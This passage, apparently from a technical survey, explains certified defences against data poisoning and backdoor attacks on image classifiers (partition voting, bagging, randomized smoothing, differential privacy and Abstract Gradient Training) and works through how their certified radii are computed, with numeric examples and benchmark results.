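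The median can also fail to show which setting is better against a larger attack. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) trained DPA again on CIFAR-10 in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. At a radius of 10, certified accuracy was 46% with 50 parts and 44% with 250. At a radius of 20, it was 19% with 50 parts and 34% with 250. With 50 parts, the maximum radius is 25, so only predictions with near-unanimous votes can reach 20.

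Small differences between medians mean little. When Levine and Feizi gave all base classifiers the same random seed instead of different ones, the MNIST medians moved from 448 to 443 and from 509 to 513.

### Label flips and trusted images

Levine and Feizi's defence against label flips, Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA), assumes that the images are not poisoned. For CIFAR-10, they first trained a network to extract useful features from all the training images, without their labels. They then trained a linear classifier for each part on those features and that part's labels.

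Trusted images also allow a more even split. The defender sorts the images by their pixel values and assigns them to parts in turn, so the parts are almost equal in size. Flipping labels doesn't change this order, whereas inserting an image would shift the position of every image after it. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, using this split instead of hashing raised the median from 606 flips to 645.

The radius formula is the same as for DPA, but one unit is now a label flip.

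| Dataset | Parts | Median radius in flips | Accuracy without poisoning | Average accuracy of one base classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 485 | 95.62% | 80.77% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 645 | 93.90% | 57.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 90.89% | 89.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 124 | 90.33% | 86.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 392 | 89.02% | 75.83% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 25 | 97.09% | 96.35% |
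| German traffic signs | 100 | 50 | 96.76% | 94.96% |
| German traffic signs | 200 | 99 | 96.34% | 91.54% |
| German traffic signs | 400 | 176 | 95.80% | 83.60% |

With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, each base classifier learns from about 50 labels under either defence. Its average accuracy is 23% under DPA and 76% under SS-DPA, because SS-DPA also learns features from all 50,000 images. Levine and Feizi also tried a single label per part for telling ones from sevens.

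Several of these medians are at or just below half the number of parts. On CIFAR-10, the median rises from 25 to 124 when the number of parts increases from 50 to 250, while accuracy hardly changes. In that range, the median depends mostly on how many classifiers the researchers chose to train.

The medians of 25 and 50 are slightly higher than the formula allows. With 50 parts and a unanimous vote, only the class with the lowest number can have a radius of 25. Any other class would lose a tie to it, so its radius is at most 49/2 rounded down, or 24. Only a tenth of CIFAR-10's test images belong to the lowest-numbered class, so certified accuracy at 25 flips cannot exceed 10%. The published median is probably the smallest attack size at which certified accuracy is below half, whereas the usual definition is the largest at which it is at least half. If both tables follow that convention, all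 their medians are one too high by the usual definition, and DPA's 9 on CIFAR-10 would be 8.

### Finite Aggregation: overlapping parts

DPA's proof assumes that every poisoned example switches one vote from the winning class to the runner-up. Finite Aggregation, a defence that Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2022, makes such switches harder by using each example to train several classifiers.

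The defender hashes the training set into *kd* small parts and copies each part into *d* of *kd* larger subsets. The defender trains a classifier on each subset and takes a vote among all *kd* classifiers. Each classifier still sees about 1/*k* of the data, and each example still affects 1/*k* of the votes. With *d* = 1, the method is DPA.

The gain comes from knowing which classifiers a poisoned example can affect. Suppose the attacker wants class *j* to overtake class *c*. Switching a classifier's vote from *c* to *j* narrows the gap by 2, and switching a vote from a third class to *j* narrows it by 1. A classifier that already votes for *j* contributes 0. For each small part, the defender adds up these amounts over the *d* classifiers that use it. The radius against *j* is the largest *s* for which the *s* highest totals add up to no more than *n*꜀ − *n*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ. The certified radius is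 the smallest of these radii over all classes other than *c*.

A toy example in the paper has six DPA classifiers, of which three vote for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which ties the two classes at 2 votes each. If "dog" wins ties, the radius is 0. With *d* = 2 there are twelve classifiers, and the votes are 6, 2, 2 and 2. In this example, no small part feeds two classifiers that both vote for "cat", so the worst a poisoned example can do is turn one "cat" vote and one vote for a third class into "dog" votes. "Cat" still wins by 5 to 4, so the radius is 1.

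Wang and colleagues applied both calculations to the same votes from the same sets of trained classifiers, so any difference in radius came from the proof. On MNIST with *k* = 1,200 and *d* = 32, the new calculation increased the radius of 58% of test images by an average of 18 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, it increased the radius of 38% of test images by an average of 1.2.

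Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy over ordinary DPA by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on German traffic signs, with almost no change in accuracy without poisoning. The CIFAR-10 gain was at a radius of 10, where certified accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, which brought the median certified radius up to at least 10. Finite Aggregation requires *d* times as much training. It used 1,600 classifiers instead of 50 on CIFAR-10, and 38,400 instead of 1,200 on MNIST.

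### Run-Off Election: a second round of voting

Under a plurality vote, the classifiers that choose neither of the two leading classes do not contribute to the gap between them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those classifiers in a second round. The first round is the usual vote, but it only selects the top two classes. In the second round, every base classifier votes for whichever of those two it scores higher.

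In the example with 58 votes for A, 30 for B and 12 for C, suppose nine of the classifiers that voted for C rank A above B. A then wins the second round by 67 to 33. If A wins ties, 18 votes must switch from A to B for B to win.

An attacker has other options, and the certificate has to cover them all:

- The attacker can push A out of the top two. Both B and C must then overtake A in the first round. Their combined deficit is 28 + 46 = 74 votes, and a switched vote reduces it by at most 3, because a vote moved from A to B also brings C one vote closer. This takes at least 25 changes.
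- The attacker can replace B with C as A's opponent in the second round and then make C win. If 20 of B's 30 classifiers prefer A to C, A would lead C by 78 to 22, and C would need 29 switched votes.

The smallest successful attack takes 18 changes, so the certified radius is 17, compared with 14 under the plurality vote. Rezaei and colleagues would report this certificate as 18, because they guarantee the prediction against attacks with fewer changes than the stated number.

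A run-off can also lower a radius. If nine of C's twelve classifiers had preferred B, A would have won by only 61 to 39, and the radius would have been 11. In practice, the run-off mostly helped, raising Finite Aggregation's certified accuracy by up to 4.79 points on MNIST, 4.73 on CIFAR-10 and 3.54 on German traffic signs. The gains were largest at large radii, and certified accuracy sometimes fell slightly at small ones. It fell because the run-off also counts classifiers that are poor at classifying the input.

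The run-off requires no extra training. For CIFAR-10 with *k* = 250, Rezaei and colleagues needed about 3 hours on one graphics processor to train the classifiers for DPA with a run-off, and about 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with *d* = 16. With *k* = 50, DPA with a run-off certified more CIFAR-10 images at radii of 15 and above than Finite Aggregation did with 32 times as much training.

Their highest figures come from a third change, which was to train *d* networks on each part with different random seeds and average their scores to decide each vote. With *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, this version with a run-off certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 20, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation. It certified 51.8% at a radius of 18, which is about twice DPA's published median radius.

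Little of that gain comes from the run-off, which added at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 when the committees stayed the same. It is also unclear whether averaging explains the rest. With committees of 16, the figure at a radius of 20 was only 27.5%, while on German traffic signs, increasing the networks from 16 to 32 added less than half a point. The smaller CIFAR-10 result may better represent what the method usually achieves.

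### Better base classifiers and bigger datasets

More accurate base classifiers widen the vote gap, which raises the radius without any change to the defence. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that this is the main remaining way to increase the radius. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs *n* clean examples to predict an input accurately, no defence trained on *N* examples can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. The intuition is that with more poisoned examples than that, a typical sample of *n* would include at least one of them.

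DPA can come within a constant factor of this limit. A defender with the best learner can split the training set into about *N*/*n* parts of *n* examples each. Most base classifiers are then right, and the radius is some fraction of *N*/*n*. The three researchers proved the conjecture for several simplified tasks, including one where each class forms a round Gaussian cloud. The conjecture does not specify the constant factor, so it does not give a maximum radius for a dataset such as CIFAR-10.

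They also tested the advice that follows from it. Changing only the data augmentation (random alterations to the training images that help a model learn more from each one) doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on German traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. These gains are much larger than those from overlapping parts or a second round. So if a new voting scheme seems to beat DPA, the improvement may come from a better training recipe unless both used the same one.

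The same ratio limits what DPA can certify on harder tasks. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) applied DPA to a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They propose *N*/*n* as an estimate of how many parts a defender can use before accuracy suffers, and used between 3 and 16 themselves. With 16 parts, no prediction can have a radius above 8 insertions or deletions, or 4 modifications, even though the dataset is more than 20 times the size of MNIST.

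Computing time was less of an obstacle than they had expected from earlier work. Because each classifier learns from less data, they made the networks narrower, dividing the width by √*k*. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for a single full-width network. Classifying the 50,000 validation images took about two minutes instead of 15 seconds. Other researchers have kept DPA's voting but changed its aim. Hash bagging, for instance, is meant to protect more of a test set against a single attack.

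### Splitting the features instead of the examples

Feature Partition Aggregation, a defence by Hammoudeh and Lowd, gives each base classifier its own columns of the data table. Its radius, counted in columns, is half the vote gap, with the same tie-break as in DPA, and is again at most half the number of classifiers.

A run-off helps here too, raising the median from 9 pixels to 12 on MNIST and from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10. The ensembles had 60 classifiers for MNIST and 115 for CIFAR-10, so each classifier used about 13 of MNIST's 784 pixels or 9 of CIFAR-10's 1,024. With so few pixels per classifier, the CIFAR-10 ensemble correctly classified 62.4% of unpoisoned test images. A version tuned for a median of 10 pixels instead of 13 correctly classified 75.0%.

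The choice of groups also affects the radius. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, and the most useful ones tend to be near the centre of the image, so Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each classifier pixels spaced at regular intervals across the whole image. Compared with random groups, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. On tables of weather records and house prices, where the columns have no such order, neither grouping method was consistently better.

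## Radii from random sampling, added noise and differential privacy

Deep Partition Aggregation fixes in advance which base classifier each training example can influence, while other defences randomise the training data. The defender finds which label the resulting models give most often, then works out how far an attacker could change how often the models give each label. The defender usually has to estimate these frequencies from a limited number of models, so most of these radii have a small probability of being too large.

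### Bagging and its three formulas

In the version of bagging that Jia and colleagues analyse, the defender draws *k* examples at random, with replacement, from the *n* training examples and trains a base classifier on them. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a classifier trained this way predicts the most likely label, and *p*₂ the probability that it predicts the runner-up. The ensemble predicts the most likely label, and the vote gap is Δ = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

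Suppose an attacker modifies *r* examples. A random subsample contains none of them with probability (1 − *r*/*n*)ᵏ, in which case the attacker cannot change the vote of the classifier trained on it. The other subsamples, a share *h* = 1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)ᵏ of the total, contain at least one modified example. In the worst case, all of their classifiers switch from the most likely label to the runner-up, so *p*₁ falls by *h* and *p*₂ rises by *h*. The prediction stays the same as long as 2*h* < Δ.

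Jia and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, to bound the worst an attack can do. Suppose the defender knows only that 80% of subsamples from the clean set lead to label A. The lemma identifies the collection of subsamples that makes up 80% of the clean draws but the smallest possible share of the poisoned draws. This collection first takes the subsamples that are impossible after the attack, because they contain an example the attacker has removed, and then fills the rest of the 80% with subsamples that both training sets can produce. Its share of the poisoned draws is a lower bound on the vote for A after the attack. The same reasoning in reverse gives an upper bound for the runner-up, and neither bound depends on how the base classifiers learn.

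Insertions and deletions lead to different conditions. The last column shows the results for 60,000 training examples, subsamples of 30 and a vote gap of 0.6, for example 80% of the votes against 20%.

| The attacker may | The prediction is safe while | Solved for *r* | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| modify | 2(1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)ᵏ) < Δ | *r* < *n*(1 − (1 − Δ/2)¹ᐟᵏ) | 709 |
| insert | (1 + *r*/*n*)ᵏ − 1 < Δ | *r* < *n*((1 + Δ)¹ᐟᵏ − 1) | 947 |
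| delete | 1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)ᵏ < Δ | *r* < *n*(1 − (1 − Δ)¹ᐟᵏ) | 1,804 |

A deletion can remove votes for the winner but cannot add votes for the runner-up. After 1,804 deletions, almost 60% of the original subsamples are no longer possible. Even if all of them had voted for the winner, the winner would still be just ahead among the rest. Insertions leave every original subsample possible but reduce the originals' share of the votes. After 947 insertions, about 37.5% of subsamples contain a new example. The other 62.5% still favour the winner by a gap of 0.6, or 37.5% of all votes, so the new subsamples would fall just short of cancelling that lead even if they all voted for the runner-up.

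The radius is also 709 under the mixed threat model, where an attacker can combine all three kinds of change. The general formula gives the smallest radius when the poisoned set is the same size as the original, which is always the case when the attacker only modifies examples.

The full theorem also subtracts two rounding terms from the gap, because the probability of any set of subsamples is a multiple of 1/*n*ᵏ. Chen and colleagues leave these terms out and describe their radius as tighter. In this example *n*ᵏ is about 10¹⁴³, so the difference has no practical effect.

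They also derive radii for two other ways of sampling. One draws *k* different examples, and the other includes each example independently with probability *k*/*n*. If the votes were the same, the modification radius would be 708 for the first and 713 for the second, compared with 709 for ordinary bagging. With large subsamples, the three radii are nearly identical.

### What "tight" means here

Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two vote probabilities alone. In the example, an attack that replaces 710 examples, one more than the certified radius, affects about 30.03% of subsamples. Before the attack, a base learner could vote for A on all of these subsamples and on another 49.97%, and for B on the remaining 20%, which matches the observed votes of 80% and 20%. If the learner also votes for B whenever a subsample contains one of the attacker's replacements,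 the result after the attack is 49.97% for A and 50.03% for B.

A real neural network trained on 30 images might well make the same prediction even if one of them were bad, so a method that accounted for how the base classifiers learn could prove a larger radius.

### Estimating the votes

Nobody can train a classifier on each of the 10¹⁴³ possible subsamples, so the defender trains *N* classifiers on random subsamples, counts their votes and calculates a lower bound on *p*₁ and an upper bound on *p*₂. Jia and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson bounds, which come from the exact binomial distribution of the counts. The radius formulas use the gap between the bounds instead of the observed gap.

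The defender chooses a failure probability α, usually 0.001. Since the same *N* classifiers label every test input, Jia and colleagues divide α equally among the test inputs and then among the classes. With 10,000 test inputs and ten classes, each bound may fail with probability 10⁻⁸. The guarantee then covers the whole test set, so with probability at least 99.9%, none of the 10,000 radii is too large.

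This caution reduces the certified radius. Suppose 800 of 1,000 classifiers vote for A and 200 for B. The observed gap is 0.6, but the lower bound on *p*₁ is about 0.72, which leaves a gap of about 0.445. The modification radius falls from 709 to about 500.

If the lower bound on *p*₁ does not exceed the upper bound on *p*₂, the method abstains and gives neither a label nor a radius. With two classes at these settings, the leading class needs about 590 of 1,000 votes to avoid abstention, so a vote of 580 to 420 is not enough. Abstentions never count as correct in certified accuracy, so even at a radius of zero, certified accuracy can be lower than the plain accuracy of the vote.

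The number of classifiers also limits the largest radius the method can certify. If all *N* agree, the lower bound on *p*₁ is (10⁻⁸) to the power 1/*N*, and the upper bound on *p*₂ is 1 minus that bound.

| Classifiers trained | Lower bound on *p*₁ after a unanimous vote | Modification radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.832 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 0.982 | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 1,363 |
| no limit | 1 | 1,370 |

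The first tenfold increase in the number of models raises the ceiling by 500, and the second raises it by only 63. The radius also depends on the size of the test set. A defender with 100 unanimous classifiers and a single input to certify would divide α among only the ten classes, and the radius would be 1,052 instead of 800. The choice of α matters less. With 1,000 classifiers, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the ceiling from 1,300 to 1,308, which agrees with Jia and colleagues' finding that certified accuracy is fairly insensitive to α.

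The limit of 1,370 comes from the subsample size. An attacker who can alter half of all subsamples could overturn even a unanimous vote, and that takes about 0.69 × *n*/*k* modifications. Larger subsamples make the base classifiers more accurate but lower this limit. For CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues used subsamples of 500 from 50,000 images, so no radius could exceed 69 modifications, or 65 with their 1,000 classifiers. Zhang and colleagues ran bagging on MNIST with subsamples of 100, which gives a limit of 393. In their experiment, certified accuracy dropped to zero after 0.66% of the training set, or about 396 examples.

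A partition of MNIST into 2,000 parts would also give each base classifier 30 images, but it could certify at most 500 modifications, because each modification can change two votes. In bagging, a modified example takes the original's place in the draw and affects only the subsamples that would have contained the original. But the partition's smaller radius has no failure probability, and it applies to the classifiers the defender has trained, not to an ideal vote over all possible subsamples.

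Trusted data can raise the radius further. Jia and colleagues significantly improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by building the base classifiers on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which they assumed was not poisoned. Chen and colleagues consider a defender who knows that some training examples are clean, adds all of them to every subsample, and samples only from the remaining, suspect examples. The radius then counts only changes to the suspect examples, so *n* in the formula becomes the number of those examples.

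### Random label flips

A defender can add noise to training examples instead of leaving some out. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) flip each training label independently with probability *q*. They predict the label that models trained on such noisy labels would give most often. The random flips partly hide any flips an attacker has already made, because the same noisy labels could also have come from the clean set.

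How well they hide it depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily someone could tell two probability distributions apart. Between the noisy versions of two training sets that differ in *r* labels, it equals *r*(1 − 2*q*) ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), so each flipped label adds the same amount. For a task with two classes, let *p* be the majority label's share of the vote. The prediction cannot change as long as

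> *r* ≤ ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))) / (2(1 − 2*q*) ln((1 − *q*)/*q*)).

Sampling alone would certify very few flips with this formula. If 1,000 models trained with *q* = 0.1 all agreed, a defender with one input to certify could conclude at α = 0.001 that *p* is at least 0.993, which certifies one flip. To certify 100 flips, the defender would have to show that fewer than one model in 10¹⁵³ disagrees. At *q* = 0.45, a vote share of about 99.5% would be enough, but models trained with 45% of their labels wrong rarely agree so strongly.

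Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear model fitted by least squares to fixed features. Its output for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the model predicts class 1 if the sum is at least one half. The random flips are independent, so the Chernoff bound limits the probability that they push the sum across that threshold. The defender can calculate a lower bound on *p* without training any models on noisy labels. The radius is deterministic, with no failure probability, and for most datasets it took no noticeable extra time to compute. If the bound cannot establish a majority, the method still predicts a label but assigns it a radius of zero.

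They tested the method on 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. An attack on an undefended network changed more than 99% of its test predictions, using at most 23 flips for each prediction. With *q* = 0.0001, the certified model classified 81.3% of test images correctly under any 23 flips. At this noise level, the formula requires a disagreement probability below 10⁻¹⁸⁴ for a radius of 23, which the researchers needed high-precision arithmetic to calculate. On CIFAR-10, the median certified robustness was about 175 flips.

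These radii come from the simple formula, which is not tight. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe a slower combinatorial calculation that certifies about twice as many flips for the same bound on *p*, so a paper using it could report double the radius for the same model. Both calculations assume that the attacker has not changed the features, which on CIFAR-10 came from a network trained without labels.

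### Gaussian noise over the whole training set

RAB, the backdoor defence of Weber and colleagues, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every training example. The defender repeats this with fresh noise to create *N* noisy training sets, trains one model on each and takes a vote. If the winner's vote share is at least *p*₁ and the runner-up's at most *p*₂, the certified radius is

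> *R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The radius is the L2 distance over the whole training set described earlier, and it does not cover changed labels.

Unlike the radius for bagging, the radius from this formula grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity. In practice, the limit comes from estimating *p*₁ with a finite number of models. If 1,000 models vote unanimously, the exact binomial lower bound on *p*₁ at α = 0.001 is about 0.993, so *R* can be at most about 2.46σ. With σ = 0.5, the value Weber and colleagues used for MNIST, that is 1.23. Ten times as many models would raise it only to 1.60. A radius of 1.23 covers turning one pixel from black to white in one training image (a distance of 1), but not two (√2, or about 1.41).

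The radius is so small for high-dimensional data because its formula does not include the number of pixels. Replacing an image can change hundreds of values, each of which adds to the L2 distance, but *R* stays at a few multiples of σ. Raising σ until *R* covered a whole image would overwhelm the training images with noise. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the MNIST training set, or 60 images with 47,040 pixel values in total. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves such a set by a distance of about 108, nearly 90 times the largest radius. Zhang and colleagues call such certificates practically ineffective for this reason.

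The models learn from noisy images but have to classify clean ones, so Weber and colleagues add one noise pattern per model to each test input. They derive the pattern from a hash of the trained model file, so the model determines the pattern and the proof still holds. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, this raised certified accuracy from around 20% to around 80% at small radii.

Their main results cover only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model, which are much harder to certify. Against a one-pixel trigger with an L2 size of 0.1, they certified 23.5% of these images on MNIST, 24.5% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on ImageNette. These percentages are not comparable with certified accuracy over a full test set, which also includes inputs an attacker would fail to change.

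RAB needs no sampling for *K*-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which take the majority label among the *K* training examples most similar to the input. If the similarity scores take a limited number of values, Weber and colleagues can compute the exact vote shares under Gaussian noise in polynomial time. The radius is then certain for the stated threat model and is not limited by finite sampling. The method worked reasonably well for spam emails described by 57 features, but on images these classifiers were much less accurate than neural networks.

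### Noise that varies by example

RAB uses the same σ for every example, although some lie much closer to a decision boundary than others. *Cert-SSBD* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) chooses a separate noise level for each training and test example by searching for the value that gives the largest radius. The formula for *R* is the same, except that it uses the input's own σ. Under a one-pixel attack, the average certified radius was higher than RAB's on MNIST (0.84 against 0.69) and ImageNette (0.36 against 0.27), but only slightly higher on CIFAR-10 (0.33 against 0.32). At a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, RAB certified more triggered images (8.35% against 3.50%).

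The change undermines the usual proof, which compares the same noise distribution at two places. If each input has its own noise level, two nearby inputs can have overlapping certified regions with different labels. Qiao and colleagues therefore store every certified input with its label and region. If a new input lies inside a stored region with a different label, the method gives it the stored label. If only the regions overlap, the method shrinks the new one. A radius can then depend on which inputs the defender certified earlier, so certifying them in a different order might produce different radii. In their experiments, no regions with different labels overlapped.

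Even with the stored regions, an attacker who alters the training examples may also alter the noise, because the defender calculates the noise levels from the data received. The theorem compares models trained on clean and poisoned data with the same noise levels, so its guarantee holds if those levels would have been the same without the attack. A fixed σ always meets this condition.

### Sampling and noise together

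BagFlip, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, first draws a subsample as in bagging. It then keeps each feature and label with probability ρ and otherwise replaces it with another possible value. It adds the same kind of noise to the test input to defend against backdoors. When ρ = 1, it adds no noise and is ordinary bagging.

The defender must fix *s*, the number of entries an attacker may change in each poisoned example, before calculating the radius. The method then searches for the largest number of poisoned examples, *r*, for which the Neyman–Pearson lower bound on the vote stays above one half. Calculating the bound means considering every possible noisy subsample, which Zhang and colleagues group by two counts. The first is the number of poisoned examples in the subsample, and the second is how many more entries differ from the clean data than from the poisoned data. Subsamples with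 the same second count have the same ratio of probability under the clean set to probability under the poisoned set, so the lemma can treat them together.

Even so, preparing the radii for MNIST would have taken 85 hours. The researchers cut this to two hours by counting all subsamples with an improbably large number of poisoned examples as lost votes. The radius remains valid but may be slightly smaller. The same step takes 16 seconds for bagging.

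Whether the added noise is worthwhile depends on *s*. For attacks that change one pixel in each poisoned MNIST image, BagFlip with ρ = 0.8 certified 46% of test images with 1% of the training set (600 images) poisoned. Bagging certified none, because its proof treats a one-pixel change as a complete replacement and could cover at most 393 poisoned images. When the attacker could replace whole images, bagging did better, certifying 85% of test images with about 160 poisoned images, compared with 75% for BagFlip. BagFlip's advantage on MNIST disappeared once the attacker could change eight or more pixels per image.

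BagFlip certified useful radii against backdoors on MNIST and a set of malware files, but almost none on CIFAR-10 or a larger malware dataset. When Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with RAB, they did not divide α among the test inputs, because RAB's published results treated each input separately. Each BagFlip radius in that comparison is therefore wrong with probability at most 0.001, but the probability that at least one is wrong can be much higher.

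### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of randomised learning algorithms, meant to ensure that a trained model reveals little about any one person in its training data. A learner is ε-differentially private if changing one training example multiplies the probability of any set of possible models by at most exp(ε). After *r* changes, the factor is at most exp(*r*ε), so a private learner also limits what a poisoner can achieve. A common weaker version of the definition also allows a small extra probability δ.

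*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies this to an attacker who wants to reduce a non-negative quantity, such as the model's accuracy. If the quantity's average over the randomness in training is *J* on clean data, the average is still at least exp(−*r*ε) × *J* after *r* changes. Reducing the average by a factor of τ therefore takes at least ln(τ)/ε changes. With ε = 0.1, an attacker needs at least seven changes to halve it.

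Jia and colleagues use this result to certify accuracy, with ε = 0.3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At those values, a model with an expected accuracy of 95% on clean data keeps at least 52% after two changes, and the guarantee reaches zero at 35 changes. The guarantee applies to the average accuracy over all the models that training might produce and gives no radius for a single input.

Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on two private learners. The attacks succeeded when they changed enough examples, but did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. The real protection may therefore be stronger than the bound guarantees, though a better attack might come closer to the bound.

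Later work derives radii for single inputs. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) defines the prediction as the label that private training would most often produce, as in bagging. For an ε-differentially private learner, the argument is short. After *r* changes, the winner's probability is at least exp(−*r*ε) × *p*₁ and the runner-up's at most exp(*r*ε) × *p*₂. The prediction is safe as long as the first is larger, which means

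> *r* < ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) / (2ε).

When the top two labels have probabilities of 80% and 20%, differential privacy gives a certified radius of 6 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.3. To match bagging's radius of 709 modifications at the same probabilities, ε would have to be below 0.001. A defender who estimates the probabilities by training repeatedly has to add confidence bounds. A company that releases one privately trained model gets no pointwise certificate for that model.

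The unit of the radius depends on the definition of privacy. The radius counts modifications if "changing one example" includes replacing it, and is in symmetric difference if it means only adding or removing one. The 2022 work concerns federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data, and its radius is measured in users. A radius of 3 covers three malicious users, however many examples each controls.

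Privacy bounds also tend to be loose, because they reduce the learning algorithm to one or two numbers. Wang and colleagues, who certify single features, describe a similar development for altered test inputs. The first smoothing certificates there came from differential privacy, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma later gave tight ones. Private training does not easily improve the other methods either. Weber and colleagues used it for RAB's base models and saw no significant gain in certified accuracy. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends privacy-based certificates to backdoors.

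## Radii from analysing the training process itself

Some methods follow an ordinary training run and calculate how far poisoned data could push the model's parameters, whereas the certificates for voting and random sampling do not depend on how each base classifier learned. The training-based methods need only one model, and they can account for how little one bad example among thousands usually changes it.

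With these methods, the defender chooses a budget, such as ten label flips, and calculates what the model might predict after any attack within it. To find a radius, the defender repeats the calculation with larger budgets until the guarantee fails. If the defender tries 10, 20 and 50 flips, and the guarantee for a prediction holds at 20 but not at 50, its certified radius is 20, though testing budgets between 20 and 50 might raise it.

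### Bounding the parameters step by step

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT). AGT keeps a lower and an upper bound on every parameter and updates both at each training step, so that no attack within the budget can push a parameter outside its bounds.

A model with one weight, *w*, shows how an update works. It multiplies the input *x* by *w* and predicts +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its training inputs are 1 and 2, labelled +1, and −1 and −2, labelled −1. The weight starts at 0, and every step uses all four examples and a learning rate of 0.1. For an input *x* with label *y*, the loss is (*wx* − *y*)²/2 and its gradient is *x*(*wx* − *y*). The attacker may flip one label.

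In the first step, the gradients are −1, −2, −1 and −2. Their average is −1.5, so *w* rises to 0.15. If the attacker flips the label of 2 or −2, that example's gradient becomes +2, the average is −0.5, and *w* rises only to 0.05. After one step, *w* therefore lies between 0.05 and 0.15.

The second step has to allow for every weight in that range:

- With clean labels, the inputs 1 and −1 each have a gradient of *w* − 1, which lies between −0.95 and −0.85. The inputs 2 and −2 each have a gradient of 4*w* − 2, which lies between −1.8 and −1.4. The four gradients add up to between −5.5 and −4.5.
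- A flip can raise this sum by at most 4, so after poisoning it lies between −5.5 and −0.5, and the average lies between −1.375 and −0.125.

> new lower bound = 0.05 − 0.1 × (−0.125) = 0.0625
>
> new upper bound = 0.15 − 0.1 × (−1.375) = 0.2875

The attacker can reach only weights between 0.0875 and 0.2625. AGT's range is wider because each bound uses two different weights at once. The lower bound starts from *w* = 0.05 but subtracts a gradient that occurs only at *w* = 0.15. This error grows with every step.

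| Training step | Lowest and highest weight after at most one flip | AGT's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 to 0.150 | 0.050 to 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.088 to 0.263 | 0.063 to 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.116 to 0.347 | 0.041 to 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.137 to 0.410 | −0.015 to 0.562 |

After four steps, AGT's bounds include negative weights, so it can no longer guarantee that the model labels the input 1 as +1, and the certified radius falls from 1 to 0. The robust radius stays at 1, because no single label flip makes the weight negative, but flipping the labels of both 2 and −2 does.

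For a neural network, AGT carries intervals forward through the layers to bound the outputs and then backward to bound the gradients. For each parameter, it picks the *n* examples whose poisoning would move that parameter furthest. This loosens the bounds further, since a real attacker has to poison the same *n* examples for all parameters. After training, AGT uses the same parameter bounds for every test input. It certifies a prediction if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of any other class.

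An attacker who can replace an example with anything could produce a gradient of any size. To cover such attacks, AGT clips every entry of every example's gradient to between −κ and κ, where the defender chooses κ. The certificate then applies only to a model trained with the same clipping.

AGT's budget *n* is the number of examples the attacker can poison in each batch, the group of examples used in one training step. An attacker could put all the poison in one batch, so the radius for the whole training set is only *n*. For example, a certificate for 600 flips in each batch of 6,000 gives a radius of 600 flips, even if the training set has a million examples.

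AGT typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but its bounds are often too loose to be useful. They tend to get exponentially looser as the network gets deeper, and are especially loose for the usual loss function when there are many classes. Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get meaningful guarantees.

*Abstract Gradient Training* also compares AGT with partition voting on label flips in MNIST, with each image first compressed to 32 features without using the labels. AGT certified fewer images than an ensemble of 3,000 classifiers at every number of flips tested. The paper reports that the ensemble took about 20 hours of computing and AGT took a few seconds.

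### Tightening the bounds

In the one-weight example, the slack disappears if the calculation treats the old weight as the same number wherever it occurs. The update then simplifies to 0.75*w* + 0.025*S*, where *S* is the sum of each input times its label. *S* is 6 for clean data and at least 2 after one flip. Substituting the lowest values of *w* and *S*, then the highest, gives the exact range at every step.

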